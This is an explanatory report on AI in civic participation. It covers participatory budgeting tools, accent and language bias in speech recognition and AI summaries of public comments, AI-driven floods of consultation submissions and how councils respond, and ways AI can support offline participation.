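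*Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (Sousa, Silva and colleagues, 2025) examines São Paulo's Citizen Budget, which sets aside 10 million reais for each of 32 districts. Many proposals are as vague as "improve healthcare", with no location or cost. A drafting tool that asked follow-up questions would help with those.

AI writing help would do less for proposals that fail for other reasons. In 2025 city officials judged about 30% of the assessed proposals unfeasible, mainly because they conflicted with existing plans. A chatbot without access to those plans would improve the writing but leave the conflict in place. The researchers therefore want the city to organise its planning documents, budget rules and past project costs into data that an AI assistant can check.

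AI might also help with appeals. Elected local councils can challenge a rejection, but they have five working days to give detailed technical or legal reasons. In 2025, 73% of the 217 appeals came from districts with better organised councils. Drafting help could matter more to a weaker council writing an appeal than to a resident writing a proposal, though only 18% of appeals changed the decision.

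Better drafts would not solve the larger problem of falling participation. The number of votes in the Citizen Budget dropped from 43,000 in 2021 to 6,070 in 2025. About 92% of visits to the platform come from computers and 8% from mobile devices, although people in the poorer outskirts mostly go online by phone. An assistant available only on the existing site would mainly reach people who already use the site. To keep AI from adding new inequality, Sousa, Machado and Vaz recommend training, offline options and monitoring of who takes part and who succeeds.

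São Paulo has not yet introduced the assistant, and the researchers call for small pilots first. The city could introduce it in some districts a year before the others, much as Change.org staggered its rollout by country. It could then compare how many proposals from each district pass the feasibility check and win votes, and whether those proposals come from more first-time submitters.

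## Does AI analysis of contributions hear everyone equally?

Officials increasingly use AI sense-making tools to read residents' comments, and residents can't see whether their points reached anyone. Some people's contributions are more likely than others' to be lost in the analysis. But officials without AI also skim and leave things out, so the useful comparison is with the human analysts whose work the tools take over.

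### From a comment to a briefing

Tools differ in detail, but a typical one takes six steps, and each puts different contributions at risk.

| Step | What the software does | Contributions most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Turns speech, scans and attached files into plain text | Strong accents, handwritten pages, unusual file formats |
| Translation | Puts all the text into one language | Minority languages, local idioms |
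| Numerical representation | Turns each comment into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning | Dialect, slang, languages that are rare in the model's training data |
| Grouping | Puts comments with similar numbers together | Views that only a few people hold |
| Summary | Describes each group, or the whole set, in a few sentences | Minority opinions, details within a large group |
| Handover | Shows officials the themes, usually the most common first | Themes near the bottom of the list |

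A model turns a sentence such as "Cars don't stop for the children at the school gate" into a list of several hundred numbers, and it gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. "Drivers speed past the primary school" would get a list close to that one, and a comment about library opening hours would get a distant one. Software can then measure the distance between any two comments. A common grouping method, k-means, assigns every comment to one of a fixed number of groups.

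If a blind resident asks for an audible signal at the school crossing, the software will probably group his comment with dozens of others about traffic outside the school. A summary of that group as "residents want a safer crossing" would be accurate but would leave out the audible signal.

Some contributions are lost before any analysis starts. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal rules, but only about 71% yielded usable text, because some records were inaccessible and the software couldn't read some PDFs. The usable share ranged from 43% at one agency to over 95% at several others. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, found that the US government's official download service for comments gave no links to attached files, so they had to get the files another way. An analyst who relied on that service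 would have missed what people wrote in attached letters instead of in the comment box.

Handwriting raises the same problem, including on the paper forms that a council scans into its system. When the British charity Nesta asked members of the public about Consult, a government analysis tool, some suggested that AI could interpret handwritten and audio responses and translate those in other languages. This would help more people take part, provided the software transcribes and translates their responses accurately.

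### Speech recognition by accent, age and language

Voice input could help people who find typing or writing hard. Researchers measure speech recognition errors by word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. A rate of 10% means about five mistakes in a 50-word comment.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that the systems handled worst. The average gap in error rates ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese-accented English. In a 50-word comment, that means roughly 5 to 13 extra mistakes. Choosing the worst accent each time makes the gaps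 larger than most speakers would experience. But most of the recordings were of people reading aloud, and some of the latest systems still had a gap of about 20 points on unscripted speech.

Newer systems did not reliably do better. The gap narrowed clearly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, the British and Irish set, the gap widened again with the most recent releases, and for the last system tested it was back at the long-run average of about 9 points. On the English of people whose first language is Nkore, a Ugandan language, a 2023 system from Meta did 65 points worse than the OpenAI system before it. Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers use. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports addressed accent variety at all, so a new version can get much worse for some speakers without its developers noticing.

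Speech recognition software has particular trouble with short answers. *CARB* (2026) reports error rates of 34% to 68% for single-word responses, with more errors for stronger accents. This is a problem for automated phone lines that ask callers for a yes, a no or a street name. Giving the software some context for the answer reduced errors by 2% to 8%, but it also made the software more likely to write down the expected answer when the speaker had said something else. A consultation could therefore lose the unexpected answers, which may be the ones officials most need to hear.

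The evidence on age is less consistent. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews earlier studies. Most found that speech recognition made the most errors for children, fewer for older people and the fewest for non-elderly adults, but one found no effect of age. Memory problems may also raise error rates. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites error rates of 15% to 34% for cognitively healthy older people and 23% to 34% for people with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia.

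Speech recognition accuracy also varies by language. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) tested eight models on psychiatric interviews in India. Almost all made the fewest errors in English, more in Hindi and the most in Kannada, a major language of southern India.

Voice services often make the most transcription errors for the people who would benefit most from them, such as older residents and those who struggle to write in the official language. A comment's theme can still be clear when several words are wrong, but a mistake in a street's name makes a request about that street useless. Reading the transcript back to callers would let them catch such mistakes.

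### Minority opinions in AI summaries

Even with a perfect transcript, an AI summary may leave out a person's view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a 2025 study, measured how often this happens. Researchers asked 300 Americans for a written opinion on each of ten questions, 3,000 opinions in all, on topics such as tariffs and tipping. Five AI models wrote 750 summaries from sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, six for each one. Each judge first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary represented it. The judges also rated how informative, neutral and suitable for making policy the summary was.

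To compare 18 models on far more summaries, the researchers trained a small AI model to predict the human ratings. Its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best general-purpose chatbot they tried for the same task reached about 0.20.

They then collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented people who said yes less well than those who said no. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on an open question about how AI changes people's lives. These gaps equal about two-thirds and one-sixth of a point on the judges' five-point scale, where one point corresponds to 0.125. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall score.

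The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, whether or not their writers felt they were in a minority. These scored about 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. They overlapped very little with the opinions of people who felt they were in a minority, who often wrote hesitantly, for example that they weren't sure and needed more data. One unusual opinion was that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. A resident can therefore be at a disadvantage because her argument is rare or because she sounds unsure of it.

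These gaps need careful interpretation because the judge was a model with only moderate accuracy, and a vague opinion may score badly against any summary because there is little in it to match. A short summary also can't give every view equal space, and one that reflects how many people hold each view will cover the common ones better. That is reasonable if officials want to know what most people think, but it is a serious fault if they want to learn something new, because one comment from a wheelchair user about a kerb may be more useful to a planner than 200 about parking.

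Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100 but not beyond that, so collecting more comments doesn't solve the problem. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), having the model work out how common each view is before it writes can improve coverage of minority opinions in large models but works less consistently in small ones. A city that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to save money or protect residents' data, may have to check its summaries more closely.

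### Speaking order, language and party

A summary can fail a speaker by leaving her out or by attributing to her things she didn't say. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) measured these failures separately in five AI models' summaries of 50 European Parliament debates, which contained 1,242 speeches from 2005 and 2006.

Ordinary measures compare the whole summary with the whole debate, so they can miss when a summary omits a speaker or attributes a position to the wrong person. Cunningham and colleagues showed this with an invented debate in which three people argue about spending money on doughnuts. A common measure gave 0.71 to a summary that omitted one speaker and 0.72 to one that swapped two speakers' positions, but 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase.

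The researchers checked how well the summary represented each speaker. A separate AI model read only the summary and reconstructed what each person had said, and the researchers compared this with the original speech. If much of the speech was missing from the reconstruction, the summary had left the speaker out. If the reconstruction contained things that weren't in the speech, the summary had misrepresented the speaker. Three human experts checked a sample of the reconstructions and rated 96% of them accurate.

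When a speaker spoke made the most difference. Cunningham and colleagues modelled how faithfully a summary represents a speech from its place in the debate, x, which runs from 0 for the first speaker to 1 for the last. For Claude Sonnet 4 summarising a whole debate in one go, the formula is

z = −0.174 − 4.410x + 3.311x²

and the predicted score, between 0 and 1, is 1 / (1 + e^−z). The table applies the study's figures to three of the models. "Stepwise" means that the model first summarised each speech under fixed headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combined all the positions, all the arguments and so on, and only then wrote the summary.

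| Model | Method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One go | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Stepwise | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | One go | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | Stepwise | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | One go | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | Stepwise | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The stepwise method treated speakers more evenly, although with Claude Sonnet 4 the first speaker lost some accuracy while the middle one gained. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on the bias. A shorter version of the method, which skipped combining positions and arguments, backfired with the two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, helping the last speakers much more than those in the middle.

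Comments in a consultation file are often ordered by date, so people who answer in the middle weeks could be at a disadvantage. The risk is probably smaller for short comments, since researchers found no meaningful effect of order in the tariff and AI opinions. GPT-5's results also suggest that better models reduce the problem.

Language had a smaller effect, but the stepwise method did little to remove it. Summaries were less faithful to speeches in languages with less text online, such as the EU's smaller ones. Cunningham and colleagues expected this gap to disappear when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, but it didn't. Translators had often worked through a third language, so some of the meaning may have been lost before any AI was involved. The faithfulness measure also relies on software that handles small languages less well, and there were few speeches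 in those languages. The result is good evidence that summaries represent minority-language speakers less faithfully, but weaker evidence that AI translation is the cause.

The OECD warns that because developers train AI mainly on English, Spanish and Mandarin, it may not process or value consultation contributions in other languages in the same way. At a webinar held by People Powered, Ya-wei Chou of the FNF Global Innovation Hub in Taipei said that AI models often misrepresent communities that don't speak English. For a resident who can't write in the official language, though, an imperfect translation may be better than no way to comment.

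Most of the models, especially the Claude models, also included more of what left-of-centre parties said than of what other parties said. The difference came from leaving out less of the left-of-centre speeches, not from misstating other parties more. With the small models, it appeared only under the stepwise method, because summaries written in one go left out so many speakers from every party.

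### Arguments from experience

Many residents can offer only personal experience, not statistics or legal arguments. Spangher and colleagues' DOCKET benchmark suggests that AI models rarely argue from personal experience. The researchers gave models the text of proposed US federal rules on 558 topics and asked how each rule should change. They then used AI to extract the claims from the models' answers and from 13,824 real comments on the same rules, and compared the two sets.

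Of the claims made by the model GPT-5 mini, 60.3% were procedural, compared with 15.7% of people's. Claims from experience made up 0.8% of the model's claims and 5.8% of people's, and moral and other value-based arguments made up 4.5% of the model's and 26.6% of people's. The model's share of claims from experience was about one-seventh of people's, but people's share was already low, and the gap in value-based arguments was much larger in percentage points. Comments on federal rules are unusually technical, so people probably draw on experience more often when they write to a council about their own street.

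However, the models in this benchmark wrote their own feedback without seeing the public's comments on the rule, so the results show which arguments they tend to make, not which ones they would leave out of a summary. Part of the problem was missing information. When the researchers gave GPT-5 facts taken from comments on other rules, the share of its claims that matched a real comment rose from 18.1% to 24.7%. Telling it to write as a member of a particular group, such as a labour union, raised the share only to 20.3%. A summarising tool works from people's comments, so it should do better. Spangher and colleagues still worry that a tool with the same tendencies would give an agency the views of a typical lawyer, which the agency already knows.

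A small study gives some support to the worry that AI analysis misses things human readers notice. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), human researchers found nine themes in material about virtual-reality training, while two versions of GPT-4o found six each. Three of the nine human themes appeared in neither AI analysis. The human analysis gave more weight to emotional distress and personal context, and the AI analyses to systems and procedures. GPT-4o is an old model now, and one small study can't show how general the pattern is.

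If the pattern carries over to consultations, it will hurt some groups more than others. In the DOCKET data, 67% of law firms' comments were mainly about legal questions and 63% of industry's were about costs, while individuals' concerns were spread much more widely. Three-quarters of labour unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. Company lawyers already write in the style that the models favour. A mother who writes that a van nearly hit her daughter at the school gate on Tuesday morning may find her comment summarised as "residents raised concerns about road safety", without the place, the time or the near miss.

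Details that a summary leaves out can affect the outcome, because officials who rely on the summary can't adopt suggestions they don't see. Spangher and colleagues found that when US agencies added new provisions to a rule, they took wording directly from 26% of the comments linked to those provisions.

### How human analysts compare

Without AI, analysts usually read a sample of responses, list the themes they find and sort the remaining responses into them. The UK's Department for Transport recommends a sample of 100 to 200 responses, and its teams sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to large consultations. Rare views can easily be missed this way. If 20 out of 20,000 people raise the same point, a random sample of 150 responses has only about a 14% chance of including any of them. If 200 people raise it, the chance is 78%.

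AI tools process every response, including those that people might never open. The Department for Transport's Consultation Analysis Tool also looks specifically for rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights". The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the tool, working unaided, found about 75% of the themes that human researchers had found in the same responses. Officials therefore check the themes against a random sample of responses and add any that are missing.

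Other figures, known as F1 scores, measure how well the software sorts responses into themes. The score is 1 when two sets of themes are identical and falls with each theme that appears in only one set. For example, if the software assigns themes A and B to a response and a person assigns A, B and C, the score is 0.8. The second tool in the table is Consult. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes how the government's AI team tested it on a consultation about disability benefits.

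| Tool | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Two reviewers with each other, both shown Consult's answer | 0.710 |
| Consult | Consult with a reviewer shown its answer | 0.816 |
| Transport tool | Tool with people not shown its answer | 0.75 |
| Transport tool | Tool with people shown its answer | 0.93 |

Consult's answers matched a human reviewer's more closely than two reviewers' answers matched each other, which suggests that it does this job about as consistently as people do. But the reviewers started from the software's answer and could accept it unchanged, and half of the checks took 19 seconds or less. The transport tool scored much higher when people could see its answers than when they could not, which suggests that seeing the answers raises agreement, though the two scores come from different consultations.

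Reviewers correcting Consult's work added 19,047 themes to responses and removed 6,498, so the software missed points about three times as often as it identified points that weren't there. These omissions hardly changed the ranking of the most common themes, which moved by half a place on average. However, the Incubator for AI excluded themes with fewer than 5% of responses from that check, so it doesn't show how the omissions affected minority views.

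Both teams also checked for unequal treatment. Consult was as accurate for people who reported a disability or health condition as for others, and the transport department found no systematic differences between demographic groups. This is the most direct evidence that AI analysis can be even-handed, but these checks may still miss differences that don't follow demographic lines. The transport report, quoted by Computer Weekly, warns that a model may do worse on responses that contain slang or poor English.

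Deciding what a comment is about takes judgement, whether a person or software does it. Najera and colleagues had four AI models sort 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. In a sample that the researchers also sorted by hand, the models matched them 91% to 96% of the time on whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. But when the models chose their own themes, all four agreed on only 1.4% of comments, partly because they worded similar themes differently. With a fixed list of 17 categories, they agreed on 29.9%.

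The human labels in that study were not a stable standard either, as the annotator changed 21 of them after seeing the models' labels for 40 comments. The themes officials see therefore depend partly on which model the council bought or which analyst it employed. Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and having a person review the comments on which the models disagree.

People are likely to read fewer responses themselves as AI tools spread. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* says that officials will soon use Consult on major consultations without checking every response, though they will still review the themes and can search the responses.

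In the benefits consultation, reviewers marked 4.5% of the responses they checked, about 3,200, as making a real point that none of the agreed themes covered. Consult could only assign a listed theme or none at all, so if nobody reads each response, those 3,200 could end up under the wrong theme or under none. Officials could find some of them by reading every response that Consult left without a theme.

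## What changes when some residents can send AI agents?

Councils use AI to read residents' comments, and residents can use it to send them. A drafting tool helps a resident write one comment, but she has to find the consultation and submit the comment herself. An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps on her behalf. She could ask it once to look out for anything that affects traffic near the school. It would then check the council's website every week, read new plans, draft a reply to any that affect it, fill in the form before the deadline and chase the council for an answer.

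Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use a standard division of the burdens of dealing with government. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what exists and how it works, compliance costs include forms, documents and deadlines, and psychological costs include the strain of rejections and of repeating one's story. A drafting tool mostly reduces the work of writing. An agent could reduce all three costs, including the learning costs that stop many people at the start. In the German cycling consultations, only about a quarter of citizens had heard of the process.

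### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to AI agents, or from differences in the agents' quality or number. For example, suppose a council consults for six weeks on a plan for 400 homes beside a primary school. A group of well-off homeowners wants to keep the new traffic off its street, but that would send it past the school gate. A mother who wants a crossing at the gate has no AI.

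Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. The homeowners' agents tell them about the plan on the day it appears, while the mother hears about it from another parent in the fifth week, or never. A chatbot account alone might not close this gap because, as Sharp and colleagues point out, a working agent also needs connections to other services and some skill to set up. They expect the skill to matter less as people become able to give agents complex tasks in ordinary language.

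Quality covers an agent's reasoning, speed, reliability, behaviour and access to outside tools and data. If the mother gets a basic agent, it might summarise the plan and draft a paragraph on road safety. The homeowners' paid agent might read the full transport assessment, check it against a commercial traffic database and find figures that favour the route past the school. An officer can check those figures and act on them, which is harder to do with a general paragraph.

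Quantity is the number of agents someone can run. The homeowners could assign one to each chapter of the plan and others to draft a separate letter for every member. Sharp and colleagues compare running many agents to directing a workforce rather than using a better tool. They also cite evidence that the gains shrink when agents are very similar, because their output overlaps. A planner who reads for substance would treat thirty letters making the same point as one argument, though a councillor who counts letters would record thirty objections.

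The mother still has first-hand evidence the homeowners' agents lack, because she saw a van nearly hit her daughter. If her account reaches the council, it could outweigh many of the letters.

### Experiments with unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace that the AI company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each person received a $100 budget and told the company's AI model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then negotiated for them without further human input. In two of the market's four versions, each person had an even chance of getting the stronger model, Opus 4.5, or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

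People whose agents ran on Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with a weaker agent. For the same item, sellers using Opus got $2.68 more and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People with the weaker agent hardly noticed the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant balanced, and people with Opus gave 4.05. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so people could not make up for a weaker model that way. The participants were volunteers from the company that sells both models, and the sums were small.

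*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that larger models won bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, and that the seller's choice of model mattered more than the buyer's. But in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a more capable buyer agent did not necessarily get more for the buyer, and greater capability led to more balanced deals. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results. A better agent is therefore an advantage in some negotiations but not in all.

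None of these experiments involved a consultation, and their price gaps are weak evidence of what would happen in one. In a sale, every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer, but officials who read comments can accept both a request for a crossing and one for better drains. A well-argued letter doesn't make the mother's letter worse. Rules can also limit the advantage of sending more comments. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that US law focuses on the substance of the arguments and does not require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive.

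Residents become rivals again when they want incompatible things, such as different routes for the same traffic, or compete for a fixed budget or an officer's limited time. The finding that people didn't notice their disadvantage probably applies here too, since a resident who lost to a better-researched submission sees only the final plan, while a seller can at least compare prices.

### What public bodies have seen so far

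Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries for surges in demand that strained a public service and that officials or a reputable source had linked to AI. Of the 2,288 services they considered, 84 in 11 countries met their criteria. They call such surges "agentic flooding", but in 87% of the cases AI mainly supplied text that took little effort to produce, and people almost always handled the rest of the process themselves. They saw no clear evidence yet of agents working through government websites on their own.

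The technology for this exists, so the lack of cases may be partly because a form filled in by an agent looks like any other, while a 160-page letter attracts officials' attention. It is also unclear how much of each surge AI caused, because only 25 of the 84 cases include figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared.

In several cases, very few people have sent a large number of submissions, apparently using AI. Japan's economy ministry found that 46 people had sent 3,940 comments on the national energy plan, about 10% of the total. It believes they used AI, according to a Japanese newspaper report summarised in *Massive pubic comment submission with generated AI* (2025). In the English Midlands, one resident sent more than 500 emails about a single housing application, all apparently written by AI. The emails included an error-filled 160-page report criticising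 a 35-page transport statement, according to Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*.

Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that one organised, AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. A writer in Computer Weekly put the cost of using an agent to appeal a council tax band at "one click and about 12p". At that price, 1,588 objections would cost about £190. An officer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 265 hours, or seven working weeks.

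In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. A consultant with ties to the gas industry had hired CiviClick, a firm that advertises an AI-powered campaign platform, and later said the emails "made a massive difference". Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comment sent in their name.

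This case is good evidence that money can buy a large volume of comments, but weaker evidence about AI. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in the campaign, and it wasn't clear how the firm had used it, according to the original Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech. No one can show that the comments changed the vote, either. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) describes a similar dispute in northern California, where regulators recommended delaying rules on gas water heaters.

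Fraud can also happen on a much smaller scale. The head of a London property company pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to a nightclub from neighbours who did not exist, according to Murray in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist*.

People can also inflate totals without AI. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the US government site regulations.gov could state that the comment represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its count. Marcum and Haddad (2026) tested this in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* and raised one total from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about grants, but the true figure was about 164,000.

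### How they responded, and who pays for it

Governments responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly in small ways. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made access harder in 14 and redesigned part of the service in 13. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) warns that easier access helps individuals but can overwhelm a system, which may then ration access.

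The table lists measures that make it harder to take part or to get a comment counted. The last column is mostly inference, because Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whom each measure excluded. They do cite research showing that such barriers most deter poorer people and those with weak digital skills.

| Measure | Where officials have used or considered it | Who could lose out |
|---|---|---|
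| Fees | Australia, for freedom of information requests (considered) | People with little money |
| Blocking internet addresses | Japan, for public comments | People who share a connection, for example in a library |
| Rejecting responses in batches | Germany and Japan, for public comments | People who added their own point to a shared letter |
| Proof that the sender is human | Southern California's air quality agency (considered) | People with weak digital skills or few documents |
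| Word limits | English councils (considered) | People with complicated problems |
| Explaining the issue aloud | English councils (considered) | People who find speaking difficult or work office hours |

The Southern California check shows how easily verification can lose genuine comments. If the agency had counted only confirmed comments, it would have kept two of the 172. Many of the senders who didn't reply may have been real people who missed or ignored the message. An agent that watches an inbox would confirm in time, so a confirmation deadline could favour people with the most automation.

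Identity checks discourage some people even if they have the right documents. CNIC's *Government's alarming revision of the public comment system* (2025), a statement by an anti-nuclear group, opposes tighter rules on public comments in Japan. It argues that a government employee who disagrees with a policy may need anonymity. It also defends multiple submissions, because the site limits each comment to 6,000 characters while the documents can run to hundreds of pages. In its view, people compete on the number of comments because their comments so rarely change anything.

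Schmitz and colleagues recommend strong digital identity, which would let a council limit each person to a fair number of submissions and fill in details it already holds about them. But residents without a digital identity would be shut out unless the council also accepted comments another way. A less demanding option is to ask for a postcode, as a community engagement specialist suggests in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, though a fraudster could easily invent one.

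Filtering out AI-written text is riskier because a filter cannot reliably distinguish a real resident who used AI to help her write from a fake one invented by a campaign. England's Local Government Ombudsman says AI helps people who would otherwise struggle to put their concerns into words. CNIC argues that an AI-drafted comment still represents the person who gave the instructions.

California's governor approved a bill on AI and public participation on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). As introduced, the bill would let agencies ignore AI-generated feedback and make clear that an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" under laws on open meetings and records. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), acknowledges that AI has helped individuals draft comments. An agency that wants to ignore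 AI-generated feedback still has to work out which comments came from a person who used AI.

In England, the Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* gives AI systems direct instructions for writing comments on planning applications. It recommends 800 to 1,000 words, forbids invented case law and automated mass submissions, and asks for a note that AI helped. The guidelines place almost no burden on residents, but a campaign that wants to send many comments can ignore them.

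Councils can avoid most of these side effects by using AI to read responses faster. In an initial government trial, AI cut the time needed to analyse responses to a planning consultation from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). Five more planning authorities then tried the tool. This approach keeps consultations open to everyone, although AI summaries can lose minority views.

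Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that people allowed to use a service should normally be able to send an agent in their place, and that websites should restrict agents only to prevent specific harms, by the least restrictive means. They write mainly about commercial platforms, but for a consultation their argument would favour a limit per person over a ban on bots. However, they also expect agents to disclose whom they act for, which brings back the identity check and the objections to it.

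### Could public agents help people who have none?

Sharp and colleagues also argue that agents could reduce inequality. Wealthy people already pay lawyers and advisers to deal with officials for them. A publicly provided agent could fill in forms and pursue benefits for people who can't afford that help. The researchers also discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to a useful agent. For the mother at the school gate, an agent could find the consultation in the first week, put her account of the van in the right box and ask the council six months later what happened to the crossing.

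There is some indirect evidence that AI agents could bring in more requests. Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that an app for requesting city services in Boston increased reports by 33%, and that online voter registration consistently raises enrolment. These findings don't show whether the increases came from people who had lacked help. More requests may not bring better results either. Some German social courts largely blame AI-written claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and there is no evidence that the claimants' chances of success improved.

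AI agents that take part in consultations for residents are still a projection. Schmitz and colleagues describe governments adopting AI tools mostly for officials to use, for example to analyse comments or detect fake medical certificates. The closest project Peters describes is in London, where the boroughs' shared technology office is still exploring options for agents that could connect council services and deal with residents directly.

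Such an agent would also create new risks. Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single provider could lock governments in, and that people with few alternatives would depend on their agents most and suffer most when one failed. A council that ran an agent would have a conflict of interest, because the agent's job would include helping residents object to the council's own plans. Funding an independent advice charity to run it might solve that problem, but residents would still have to know the service existed.

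## How can AI support offline participation without replacing human contact?

A resident with no phone or computer can still influence a decision if someone from the council meets her, listens and makes sure her view reaches the officials in charge. AI can help with the paperwork that follows. Developers originally meant participation platforms to replace meetings and paper, but Stempeck writes that combining them with online tools is now often the best approach.

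A hybrid design can combine online and offline contributions at the end of the process, during it, or as a resident speaks.

| Arrangement | How it works | What AI can do | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channels | Paper, telephone and the platform run side by side, and the council merges the results at the end | Read handwriting, transcribe calls, translate, flag possible duplicates | Deliver forms, answer the phone, decide how to merge |
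| Meetings that feed the platform | Organisers post a meeting's minutes and proposals online | Transcribe, translate, draft minutes | Invite people, chair, correct the minutes |
| Staffed help points | A staff member uses the platform together with the resident | Translate the conversation, simplify documents, type up speech | Explain, listen, read the text back |

Officials make the final decision in every arrangement. How they divide the other work with AI depends mostly on whether someone can check it afterwards. If software misreads a form, a person can correct the mistake from the scan. But no record shows what a resident would have said if nobody invited her or an official's brusque answer put her off.

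### Separate channels

Portugal's participatory budgeting lets people take part online or in person, according to the OECD's *Tackling civic participation challenges with emerging technologies* (2025). Separate channels suit votes such as Madrid's polls on residents' proposals, because paper and online ballots record the same information and officials only have to add up the votes.

Comments are harder to merge. If officials draft themes from the online responses and the paper forms arrive three weeks later, the forms can only confirm or contradict a list based on other people's concerns. The council can avoid this by asking the same questions in every channel and setting one deadline, early enough for staff to type up the forms before the analysis starts.

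Online and offline channels also miss different people. In Jamaica, weekday consultation meetings about a local development fund mostly attracted older residents. An online platform then drew 34 suggestions, 10 of them from members of the deaf, hard-of-hearing and blind communities, as Stempeck reports.

### Meetings that feed the platform

Decidim, the open-source platform that Barcelona started, lets organisers announce a meeting, register people for it and publish the minutes and resulting proposals. A proposal made at the meeting can then appear beside those submitted online, and people who missed the meeting can support it.

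Vital City's *Mayor Mamdani, Here's What Mass Engagement Looks Like in Practice* describes how Taiwan's vTaiwan process also combines in-person discussion with an online tool, Polis. Polis shows participants each other's statements and maps where otherwise divided groups agree. A language model summarises the map in real time.

Anything left out of an offline meeting's minutes never reaches the platform. AI transcription gives the minute-taker a fuller record, but it can make people less willing to talk. People Powered bans AI note-taking bots from its own non-public meetings to protect participants' privacy. Council meetings are usually public, but someone who tells five neighbours about her illness or immigration status may not want software to keep a record of it. Organisers can ask permission to record at each table and leave one table unrecorded.

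Stempeck describes a platform whose poll for in-person meetings works only with an internet connection, which field teams don't always have. Teams can use paper ballots when they are offline.

### Staffed help points

In Santiago, Chile, the non-profit Ciudadanía Inteligente found that residents had trouble using the pilot version of its platform, partly because many had no personal computer. Its staff went to the neighbourhood park, talked to people and typed what they said into the platform. They learned that many of the women they met had no email account of their own, so the developers removed the requirement to register with one. Usage statistics would probably not have revealed this problem, because these women had never got far enough to be counted.

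Organisers can offer help without a physical help point. For several projects, the Belgian consultancy Particitiz spent more than a week phoning everyone selected to take part, and it booked a tutorial for anyone who didn't know the tool. In Warsaw, a foundation recruited volunteer mentors who help residents turn ideas into proposals. The mentors do much the same job as the drafting assistant proposed for São Paulo, but they may also know the neighbourhood and can introduce people to one another.

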